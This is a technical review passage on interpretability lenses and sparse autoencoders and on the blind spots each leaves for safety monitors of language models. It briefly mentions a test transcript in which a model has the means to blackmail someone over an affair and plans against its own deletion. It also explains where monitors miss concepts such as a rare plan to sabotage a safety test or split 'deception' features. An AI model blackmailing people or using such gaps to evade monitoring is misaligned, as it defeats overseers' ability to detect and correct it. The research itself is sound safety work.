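In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, occupancy is close to zero. No words stand out in the scores, and the top word at one position is hardly more likely than chance to be the top word nearby. The J-lens vectors also lie mostly in a few dimensions. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar division between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images as well as text. The division was visible even with a lens fitted on a single prompt and looked much the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000, so a shortage of fitting data doesn't explain it. But all these measurements use the lens, so they can't rule out a flaw in the lens.

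An ordinary lens, which converts activations to the model's final output, can miss an answer that is present nearly from the start. Wang and Reid tested this kind of lens on Huginn, which ran the same four layers 16 times on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" ranked first only around passes 14 and 15, which would suggest that the model works out the answer late. But a lens that converts activations to the output of the fourth pass showed "Tokyo" at passes 2 and 3. Each lens could read only the one or two passes before its own target.

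For the question about the largest land animal, Wang and Reid first used four lenses with targets spread across the 16 passes. At 32 of the 67 layers, none of the words they were tracking appeared. When they used a lens for every pass, at least one of those words appeared at every layer.

The likely reason is that the effect of a small push depends more and more on the prompt as it travels through the network, so most of the effect cancels when researchers average over prompts. The J-lens could be missing content in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5 for the same reason, since those layers are the furthest from the output. But this doesn't explain why Ouro has near-empty layers even when its lenses are close enough to read them. Wang and Reid conclude that the content really is absent there.

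A monitor that uses the J-lens does not read the first third of the network. It can detect a concept that forms there only if later layers keep the concept in a form the lens can read.

### How many words fit at once

In a test with word lists, the readable part held fewer things at a time than its occupancy of 25 suggests. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in the readout at any layer from about a third of the way through the network to just before the end. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became, and only one or two were present at a single layer. The six are therefore mostly spread across layers, and a monitor that reads only one layer would miss several of them.

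Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the model had read a few animals, nearly all 80 animals on the list were in the readout, including those it hadn't reached. It couldn't have been remembering words it hadn't read, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category, which raised the scores of all its members together. When eight animals were followed by colours, the first colour removed most of the animals from the readout. So 25 active vectors may represent one or two subjects and their related words.

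The measured capacity depends on how researchers count. In a similar test on Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid found an average of 0.7 list words present when they used the ranking and 2.0 when they used the decomposition. When they counted only words with a substantial weight, the average fell to 0.1. All these figures are small, but the largest is 20 times the smallest.

A calculation leaves less room for a second concept than a topic does. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while thinking about two things. When both were topics, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they often appeared in the readout at the same token. If one was present, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they didn't affect each other. With citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2, the figure was only 9%, against an expected 29%. The answer and the fruit usually appeared at different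 tokens of the copied sentence.

A concept that drops out of the readout remains available to the model, because attention can still retrieve information from earlier positions. But someone who reads only the last position before an answer may miss a plan that was readable a few words earlier. A monitor has to read every position to make use of the lens's limited capacity.

### A small share can have a large effect

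Variance is a squared quantity, so a small share of a vector's variance corresponds to a larger share of its length. If a concept vector of length 1 has 6.5% of its variance in the readable part, which is in the middle of the range that Gurnee and colleagues found, that part has length √0.065 ≈ 0.255, about a quarter of the whole vector's length. The unreadable part has length √0.935 ≈ 0.967. The two parts are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to 1.

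Suppose a later layer checks for the concept by taking a dot product with the readable direction. The readable part would contribute 0.255 to the result, and the unreadable part would contribute nothing, even if it were ten times as long. How much a layer uses a direction therefore depends on the layer's weights as well as on the variance along that direction.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next feedforward step amplifies the readable directions, called J-lens vectors, up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) helps explain why the lens finds these directions by showing that it favours those whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. Principal component analysis, a standard method, instead picks the directions with the most variance, and in tests on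 open models these followed the same pattern much less clearly. On Qwen3-14B, however, the high-variance directions grew as much as the J-lens directions after the first five.

### Splitting concepts into readable and unreadable parts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the readable and unreadable parts of concepts directly by editing each part separately. They first built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, by recording the activation just before Sonnet 4.5 answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector as closely as possible with 16 J-lens vectors and treated the remainder as the unreadable part.

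In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. If it was going to say "soccer", for example, the researchers swapped in "rugby" and counted the swap as a success if "rugby" was then among the model's five most likely answers. They did this with the J-lens vectors, with the readable parts of the concept vectors, and with the unreadable parts.

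The second experiment used 90 two-hop questions. Its vector for an intermediate such as "China" was the average activation over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, minus the average for all intermediates. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top answer became the correct answer for the replacement intermediate.

| Edit | Naming an item: replacement in top five | Two-hop question: matching answer on top |
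|---|---|---|
| Swap the J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Swap the readable part | 59% | 61% |
| Swap the unreadable part | 5% | 28% |
| Swap the unreadable part, hold the readable part fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the unreadable part can affect the answer without going through the readable part. After an edit to the unreadable part, later layers might derive the new concept and write it into the readable part, which would then change the answer. To prevent this, the researchers held the strengths of the relevant J-lens vectors at their values from an unedited run. On two-hop questions, the edits' success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the unreadable part's effect had gone through the readable part.

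A version of the experiment with planted thoughts gave a similar result. The model reported a thought almost as often when the researchers added only the readable part of a concept as when they added the full J-lens vector. It rarely reported one when they added the unreadable part, even at several times the strength.

For these tasks, the J-lens accounts for a much larger share of the relevant computation than of the model's internal activity. The two-hop result is stronger evidence of this than the sport result. The J-lens finds directions that make the model say particular words, so editing those directions should change which sport the model names. It was less obvious that they would also control an intermediate step that the model never says.

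The gap between 59% and 5% shows that the readable direction has more effect per unit of length, not that the readable part contributes twelve times as much in normal use. In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled all edits to the same size. The unreadable part of an ordinary concept vector is nearly four times as long as the readable part, so rescaling greatly boosts the readable part relative to its natural strength. Rescaling matters less for the test that held the readable part fixed, because that test measures what the unreadable part can do on its own, and the unreadable part had no effect.

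Wang and Reid removed the first ten J-lens directions that the decomposition had picked at each activation in a range of layers. Ouro then failed all 42 questions it had answered correctly before, but it still answered 37 of them correctly when ten random directions were removed instead. Qwen3.6-27B still answered 23 of its 36 correctly, compared with 35 when random directions were removed. So a few readable directions can be essential in one model, while another gets most of its answers without them. However, the removed directions could include the answer itself, so some of the errors may come from preventing the model from saying it.

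These results don't extend to all computation. All the split experiments used concepts that a single word can name, in tasks where the model had to report the concept or reason with it. The model can still do some tasks when the readable part is removed. The simpler swap experiment, which used the same J-lens swap for questions about capitals, languages and continents, also worked much better for some concepts than for others. Gurnee and colleagues redirected the answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with small numbers. Wang and Reid also had no successes with numbers in the two looped models they tested.

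The model may calculate with numbers outside the readable part, or it may use directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. Either could explain the results for numbers, and in either case a reader of the lens could miss the relevant number. Overall variance can't show this weakness because it is an average over everything the model represents.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

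An SAE is more likely to explain much of the variance in a model's activations, because its training penalises reconstruction error. Early work found that much of the remaining error is systematic rather than random noise, which no larger dictionary could or should describe.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the SAE error from the original activation with a linear formula. They could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (its length). Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did, so a bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily remove the error. The half that the formula could not predict may be a different kind of error. Choosing features with gradient pursuit when reading an activation, instead of using the feature strengths the SAE computes, reduced this half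 only very slightly. Using the SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

An operator can compute this error for every activation and flag places where the SAE describes little of what is there. But a small error doesn't guarantee a good description. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four SAE designs tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

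These numbers can both be correct because some features contribute much more variance than others. A dictionary that captures only the few strongest features can reconstruct most of an activation while missing nearly all the others. It can also reconstruct activations well using directions that mix several true features. Nobody knows the full set of true features in a real model, so researchers can measure the variance explained but not the share of features recovered.

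The training objective can leave rare concepts without a dictionary entry. Suppose an entry for a rare concept would reduce the error by 1 whenever the concept occurs, but it occurs in only one of ten million training activations. The entry would lower the average error by 0.0000001. An entry that reduces the error by just 0.01 in one activation in a thousand would lower the average a hundred times as much. Because the number of entries is limited, training will favour the more common detail. A specific plan to sabotage a safety test could easily occur even less often than the rare concept in this example.

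A large dictionary may also split a concept, replacing one entry for deception with several narrower ones, such as false claims about test results, hidden payments and flattery. A monitor that tracks only one of these entries would miss the other kinds of deception, and the dictionary doesn't mark the entries as related.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general entry still exists and seems to work. Suppose "animal" and "spider" have perpendicular directions a and s of length one, and that any text about spiders activates both, giving a + s. With separate entries for a and s, the SAE gives each a strength of 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2α. A single entry that points along a + s can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41α. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training pushes the SAE toward the one with the lower penalty.

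When the "spider" entry absorbs the "animal" entry, "animal" still activates for animals without entries of their own but not for spiders. Someone who tested it on a few dozen animals could think it reliable. Similarly, an entry for deception could fail to activate on a common type of deception that has its own entry, even if the SAE's reconstruction error is zero.

By 2025, problems like these were showing up in practical tests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need less compute. The team announced that it would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now. Other attempts to use SAEs in practice had also failed, and their known faults included missing and absorbed features.

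Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion after a broader set of probing tests. Simple methods without SAEs did about as well at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, two uses for which SAEs had at first seemed promising. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out other uses, and SAEs that perform worse than probes on a known target may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

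Researchers still used SAEs in 2026 but expected less of them. Gurnee and colleagues call SAEs an imperfect way to divide up a model's representations, but they used them to study what lies outside the J-space. They found evidence that an SAE can improve on the J-lens in some layers. In the early part of the layers where the J-lens works, the feedforward steps amplified the best-aligned 1% of SAE features even more strongly than they amplified the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because a J-lens vector has to correspond to a single token.

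Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, took a similar view in the 2026 review of the J-lens. Nanda expected SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, but also more noise and many more unimportant concepts.

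## Concepts that take more than one token to name

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a transcript in which a model has the means to blackmail someone, the top entries were "black" and "ext", which is probably the start of "extortion". On a question whose unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot". "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as separate entries for "prompt" and "injection", and the person reading the output has to notice that they belong together.

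An alarm set to "blackmail" could therefore never go off, and one set to "black" would also go off for black coffee. Whether a concept has an entry depends on how the tokenizer splits its name, which has little to do with how familiar the concept is. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) assembled 2,400 prompts that each require an unstated concept of two to four tokens. In 877 of them, the concept is a single written word.

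The J-lens may not show even the first token of a concept's name. Gong and colleagues took 1,518 of these prompts and asked for the same facts in three different wordings. On Gemma-3-12B, the concept's first token reached the lens's top ten at some layer for 63% to 72% of the prompts, depending on the wording. On Qwen3-14B, it did so for only 3% to 19%. Qwen3-14B may not always have formed the concept under these wordings, so some of the misses may not be failures of the lens.

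Some abstract concepts may have no short name. Even if a model represented one along a single direction, the J-lens would spread it thinly over many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their failed swaps, since a concept will be barely active in the lens if the model's direction for it matches no token's vector.

### Why the gradient method stops at one token

The J-lens works on any text because the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. It computes no such score for phrases. If the tokenizer splits "blackmail" into "black" and "mail", the probability that the model writes the word next is

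P("black" | text) × P("mail" | text + "black").

The model computes the second factor only once "black" is in the text. Researchers would have to sample or insert the first token before taking a gradient for the second, and repeat this for every phrase. For single tokens, one matrix per layer covers the entire vocabulary.

Combining the fragments' vectors doesn't solve the problem. The vector for "mail" presumably has more to do with letters than with threats, and as Gong and colleagues point out, a sum of vectors is the same for "black hole" and "hole black". Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens, which didn't help either.

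### The template lens

The template lens compares texts instead of using gradients. Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word. One for "blackmail" might describe a man who demands money to keep a secret, and end just before the narrator names the crime.

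The researchers ran the passages through the model and averaged the activations at the last position, which gives a mean activation μ_w for each word w at each layer. The word's vector, or template, is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ).

Here μ is the mean over the passages for all words, and subtracting it removes what the passages have in common. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much the activations vary along each direction and which directions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, called whitening, reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot in every kind of text. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable where activations hardly vary.

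Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. The first varies widely with the formality of the text and has a variance of 100, while the second has a variance of 1. Passages that lead up to "blackmail" differ from the average by (2, 1). If the researchers used this difference as the template, a very formal text at (10, 0) would score 20, and a typical blackmail passage would score 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. Whitening divides each number in the template by the corresponding variance, which gives (0.02, 1). The formal text now scores 0.2 and the blackmail passage 1.04.

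Researchers can rank, add, remove or swap templates in the same way as J-lens vectors.

### How templates relate to gradients

There are two ways to find out which direction in an activation goes with writing "blackmail". One is to push the activation slightly and measure how the probability of the word changes. The other is to leave the model alone and compare the activations that come before the word with activations in general. A result in statistics called Stein's lemma connects the two. If activations x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for any smooth function g whose averages exist,

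E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

Let g(x) be the probability that the model writes w next. The left side is the average effect of a small push, which is roughly what the J-lens measures for a single token. The average on the right weights each activation by its probability of leading to w, so it equals P(w)(μ_w − μ). The right side is therefore the template, apart from the small term λI and the factor P(w), which changes only the vector's length.

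The lemma's assumptions hold only approximately. Activations are not Gaussian, and the probability of the next word depends on earlier positions as well as on the activation x. Yan and colleagues derived the error caused by non-Gaussian activations. This error is large when the model's output covaries with the activations' departures from a Gaussian, and it grows with distance from the output, as does the error of the linear approximation. The two lenses also have somewhat different targets, since a template comes from positions directly before a word, while the J-lens also counts effects on later positions.

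### Accuracy by word length

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on 126 multi-hop prompts whose unstated intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. A lens succeeded if the intermediate was among its top ten entries. The J-lens did well on single-token intermediates but much worse as length increased, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. On the photosynthesis question, the template lens listed the full word near the top.

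Swaps followed the same pattern. The researchers tested 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones, and checked whether the answer changed to match the replacement. In one example, the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The reverse swap on a question about Beethoven changed "German" to "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" changed neither answer.

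These results are good evidence that the model uses "Tchaikovsky" as a unit in its reasoning even though it has to write the name as several tokens. The J-lens misses it because the name is not a single token in the lens's vocabulary.

The template lens seems to work nearly as well as the J-lens on single-token concepts. In this test it was slightly worse at listing them and modestly better at swapping them. The results were reversed on the 50 prompts from the original two-hop experiment, so neither lens is consistently better on these concepts. *Template lens*, an open version for Qwen3.6-27B, reproduced the pattern by word length, but in a pilot with only 12 words.

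### Where the template lens fails

Researchers have to choose a template lens's vocabulary in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model. The vocabulary can include phrases such as "ice cream" and "what this means", which are among the 13,731 templates that *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides for Qwen3.6-27B. But there are far more possible phrases than anyone can list. Gong and colleagues built a template lens with 38,400 entries, three times the size of Anthropic's, and it contained only 25.7% of the concepts that their prompts required. With 12,800 entries it would have contained 10.8%.

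When a concept was in the lens's vocabulary, it reached the top ten at some layer 77% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the misses were therefore concepts missing from the vocabulary.

In early layers, the template lens can also show an answer that the model has not yet retrieved, as the tuned lens does for much the same reason. Passages that lead up to "Paris" often mention France and a capital city, so an activation that represents both can already score highly for "Paris".

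In the final layer, the template lens often fails to identify the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on transcripts where the next word was in the lens's vocabulary, and the word was among the top ten entries only 67% of the time. The J-lens did better at the corresponding task for tokens. Applying the model's normalisation step before reading the templates improved the template lens's result, but it still did worse than the J-lens.

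A few words also rank highly on many transcripts where they have no apparent relevance. Gurnee and colleagues delete these words from the vocabulary. This prevents the false alarms but isn't a principled solution, because the readout can no longer show those words when they are relevant.

### The oracle lens

With the oracle lens, researchers don't have to list phrases in advance, because a trained model proposes them. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Haiku 4.5 in four stages:

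1. They train a reconstructor, a model that takes any phrase and outputs an approximate template vector for it.
2. They use the reconstructor to make a large dictionary of phrase vectors.
3. They break activations down into a few dictionary phrases each, and train a second model, the oracle, to write those phrases when it receives the activation.
4. They improve the oracle with reinforcement learning, which rewards it when the vectors for its phrases add up to a better approximation of the activation.

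The method reads a new activation by sampling phrases from the oracle, converting each one to a vector with the reconstructor, and finding the nonnegative weights that best fit the activation. On held-out transcripts, the fit explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance at positions in the assistant's turns.

The oracle lens's phrases can be far more informative than J-lens entries. On the blackmail transcript, where the J-lens gave "black", the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". These came from the word "as" in an email's sign-off. For code with a bug, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", the mistake, and "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error it causes. An operator could act on phrases like these without guessing what a fragment belongs to.

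At most positions, the oracle's phrases resemble a continuation of the text. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they often comment on the situation instead. In the blackmail transcript, an email announces a plan to wipe the AI system. At the email's timestamp, the oracle wrote "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let Haiku continue from the same point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The oracle's reward doesn't distinguish between types of position, so Gurnee and colleagues think the difference lies in the activations.

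The oracle could in principle make things up, but training it against a fixed reconstructor limits this because the two can't develop a private code. That risk is greater with natural language autoencoders, where both models train together. A fluent phrase may still be only the nearest match, a problem noted in *thinkies v3*, a collection of about 1.58 million phrase vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. The nearest neighbours of "euthanizing a puppy" are mostly phrases about violence against various defenceless victims. So "blackmail him by revealing" could be the closest available wording for a more general idea, such as using a secret as leverage.

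Anthropic's examples are also selected, and results from an open version are weaker. *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tested an oracle lens on Qwen3.6-27B by giving the model buggy code without asking about it. The oracle produced ten readings of one activation at the end of each file. For bugs that cause a crash, the share of readings that described the danger was 0.40 higher than for matching code without the bug. The difference was 0.17 for a broader group of categorical bugs and zero for bugs that involve values. The false alarm rate on 24 clean files was 0.005. If this oracle's readings describe a bug, the code very likely has a problem, but if they don't, that is only weak evidence that the code is clean. This oracle may also be weaker than Anthropic's. *Oracle Lens (AO)*, a version for the same model, explained 12% of the variance before reinforcement learning and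 15.5% afterwards.

### Why 31% and 10% are not comparable

The oracle lens's 31% doesn't show that it covers three times as much as the J-lens, whose 25 or so active vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance on Sonnet 4.5, because the two figures use different measures. The 10% is a share of plain variance, in which a direction counts in proportion to how much activations vary along it. The 31% is a share of the variance after whitening, which rescales the directions so that each has a variance of 1 and all count equally.

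Suppose activations vary along eleven independent directions, one with a variance of 90 and ten with a variance of 1 each. A tool that captures only the ten small directions explains 10% of the plain variance (10 out of 100) but 91% of the whitened variance (10 out of 11). A tool that captures only the large direction explains 90% of the plain variance but 9% of the whitened variance. The two measures can therefore rank the same tools in opposite orders.

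The figures also come from different models, and the 10% leaves out the share due to chance. To find out which lens covers more activity, researchers would have to apply both to the same activations and use the same measure.

### Letting the model complete the fragment

Gong and colleagues' own method, the Concept Lens, expands fragments from the J-lens into phrases. One of their prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the expected intermediate concept is "black hole", but on Llama-3.1-8B the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. The Concept Lens takes up to 60 tokens from the J-lens's top 100 and has the model complete each into a phrase of at most four tokens, with the original prompt in context. It keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

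Gong and colleagues next compute a vector for each candidate phrase. The model reads an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They record the activations during that sentence and subtract the average activations for other concepts, so the remainder should come mainly from the remembered phrase. They then rank the candidates and all the ordinary tokens by how well each matches the original activation. In this case, "black hole" came first.

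The vectors were tested on 500 single-token words, each split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector from the split word was closest to the original word's J-lens vector in at least 98% of cases on every model. For vectors built directly from the fragments, this was true in at most 67% of cases.

On each of the 2,400 prompts, a method succeeded if the unstated concept was among its top ten entries at any layer in a range fixed beforehand. The researchers also tried their method with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens from Nanda's team. The R-lens changes how gradients pass through some parts of the network to get clearer readings from early layers. The figures are percentages.

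| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | R-lens version without the fragment clues | Template lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 41.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 46.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 52.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 55.3 | 23.5 |

Both versions of the Concept Lens beat the template lens on every model, mainly because they don't depend on a fixed list. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to every method's candidates, the template lens's scores rose to 67–81% and the Concept Lens's to 80–99%.

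They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's answers. A swap counted as clean if the replacement's answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out. The Concept Lens produced clean swaps in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model, and the template lens in only 1% to 10%. The template lens did much worse here than Anthropic's tests of template swaps would suggest. The two sets of tests used different models and editing procedures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

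The Concept Lens can also pick up judgements that no single word expresses. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. The readout favoured "youngest person" on the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" on the contradictory one.

The methods need very different amounts of preparation. For Qwen3.6-27B, with a J-lens already available, the Concept Lens needs at most 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor to cover 52 layers. The template lens needs 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for writing the passages. Gong and colleagues estimate 2,000 to 4,000 hours for an oracle lens that reads a single layer. They also compared the Concept Lens with an open oracle lens at the only layer that the oracle lens could read, and all the results were poor. The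 right concept appeared in the output for 2.2% of the prompts with the oracle lens, 1.1% with the Concept Lens using the J-lens, and 2.8% with the Concept Lens using the R-lens. That layer comes just before the ones where concepts are easiest to read on this model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

These prompts all describe the missing concept, which makes them easier than the problem a safety monitor would face. A model can often guess "black hole" from the description alone, and the R-lens version still found 41% to 55% of the concepts without any fragment clues. The ranking step does depend on the activation. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed but substituted the activation from a different prompt, the share of correct concepts in the top ten fell from 69% to 4% on Qwen3.6-27B. But this step can only rank the candidates it receives, and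 if a model had a hidden plan that nothing in the prompt hinted at, the right phrase might never be among them.

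## Information held in combinations of directions

Even a lens with an entry for every concept, however many tokens its name takes, would only output a list of concepts with a score for each, and some of what a model represents doesn't fit into a list. A model can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two directions to describe. A single direction can respond to several unrelated topics. A list of the people and actions in a situation leaves out who did what to whom.

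### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A place on a map is reducible because separate scores for latitude and longitude describe it well. Dog breeds may take up many dimensions, but they are reducible too, because a dog usually has one breed and a list can give each breed its own entry.

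Researchers found candidate multi-dimensional features by grouping the entries of sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries. Two perpendicular entries would be enough to describe any point on a circle, but both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE is therefore likely to learn many entries spaced around the circle, with neighboring entries pointing in similar directions. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order.

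A circle suits calendar arithmetic because the days of the week repeat. In an idealised version, Monday is at 0° and each later day is 51.4° further round, a seventh of a full turn. Adding three days means rotating by 154.3°. Saturday is at 257.1°, so three days later is 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for Tuesday.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked 49 questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, the models answered 125 and 143 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation at the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Further tests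 with points inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral uses a point's angle to identify the day.

This is good evidence that the models use the circle to represent the starting day. It doesn't show that they compute the answer by rotation, although earlier researchers found such a method in small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic. Having a circle also isn't enough to do the arithmetic, since GPT-2 has one and answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

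A probe for a single day would measure only part of the circle. The table shows each day's reading along a "Monday" direction in the idealised version, and how ablating that direction would affect each day's representation.

| Day in the activation | Angle | Score for "Monday" | Nearest day after ablating "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | none |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | Wednesday |
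| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | Wednesday |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | Wednesday |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | Saturday |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | Saturday |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | Saturday |

The "Monday" score is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them. A list of scores for all seven days always ranks the correct day first, but its two neighbours each score 0.62, so a reader might think the model is representing three days. The list is also ambiguous for times between days, because Mistral places very late on Monday closer to Tuesday, and an activation that contains both Monday and Tuesday would point in a similar direction.

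Ablation is more misleading. The model represents Monday and Tuesday in the same plane, so removing the "Monday" direction while it processes a question about Tuesday might make it answer as if the question were about Wednesday. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model uses Monday to work out Tuesday.

### Why number words resisted the swaps

A similar problem may explain why J-lens swaps at normal strength worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Gurnee and colleagues tested four categories, and number words were the least aligned with their own J-lens vectors before any edit.

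Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number tokens are the wrong ones. The circles make the second explanation more plausible, because a number could also be a combination of several directions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found features responding to all numbers with the same last digit. If a model represents "seven" partly through such features, swapping one vector for another would change only some of those features. But the J-lens can read some numbers, since it showed the steps of a calculation in the right order.

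To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could build a vector for each number from texts that imply it, as Gurnee and colleagues did for intermediates such as "China". For "three", the texts might mention the sides of a triangle and the wheels of a tricycle. Researchers would then swap these vectors on the questions where the J-lens swaps failed. If the new swaps also failed, the model might have looked up the answer before the edited layers, so the result would not favor either explanation.

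If the swap worked, researchers could split each number's vector into a readable part, which can be built from the J-lens vectors of any tokens, and a remainder. If swapping the readable part changed the answer, the number was in the J-space all along, and the original experiment used the wrong vectors. If the answer changed only when they swapped the remainder, with the readable part held fixed, the model must be using information outside the J-space. The difference matters for monitoring because choosing better J-lens vectors would solve only the first problem.

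### One direction with several meanings

A label can also be wrong because it covers only one of the things a direction responds to. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) looked for meanings that labels of neurons and SAE entries miss. For each neuron or entry, they collected 1,000 text excerpts that strongly activate it, sorted them into five groups by meaning, and had a language model describe each group. Earlier methods usually give one description for all the excerpts.

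Kopf and colleagues found that one neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to words such as "a" and "an" before certain nouns, although an earlier label suggested that it might have a single meaning. An operator whose label covered only one of these three would often misunderstand why the neuron was active.

The researchers scored each description by generating texts that fit it and checking whether the neuron responded more strongly to these than to ordinary texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the older single labels. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the best of five descriptions will score well even if all five are poor. When they used descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of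 five still scored 0.65. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is better evidence that the extra descriptions capture something real.

The method didn't help with SAE entries. The best of its five descriptions scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and 0.54 on Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Single labels from a competing method scored 0.57 and 0.58. The five descriptions of a Gemma Scope entry were usually similar, as they should be if the entry has one meaning. But with scores this close to chance, the descriptions may all be bad in the same way.

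A direction can respond to a single concept and still affect several when researchers change it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this using artificial sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found that most features responded to only one of the four properties. But each property was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

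They then took the feature that best matched each value of a property, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal strength. Probes on the final layer measured how much this changed the target and everything else. Selectivity is the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in the values of the other properties. With standard SAEs and little correlation between properties in the training data, average selectivity was 0.29 on Pythia and 0.25 on Gemma. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The type of SAE that did best on average in this setting scored 0.84 on Pythia and 0.45 on Gemma.

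When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. The side effects must therefore come from each feature affecting several properties by itself, probably through what later layers do with it, rather than from features interfering with each other.

These side effects are more of a problem for interventions than for monitoring. A feature that responds only to past tense is a good detector of past tense, even if forcing it to five times its usual maximum changes other things too. But researchers who edit a "deception" feature may also change the tone or the subject. The models tested were small and the sentences simple, so the side effects may be larger or smaller in a large model.

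### Who did what to whom

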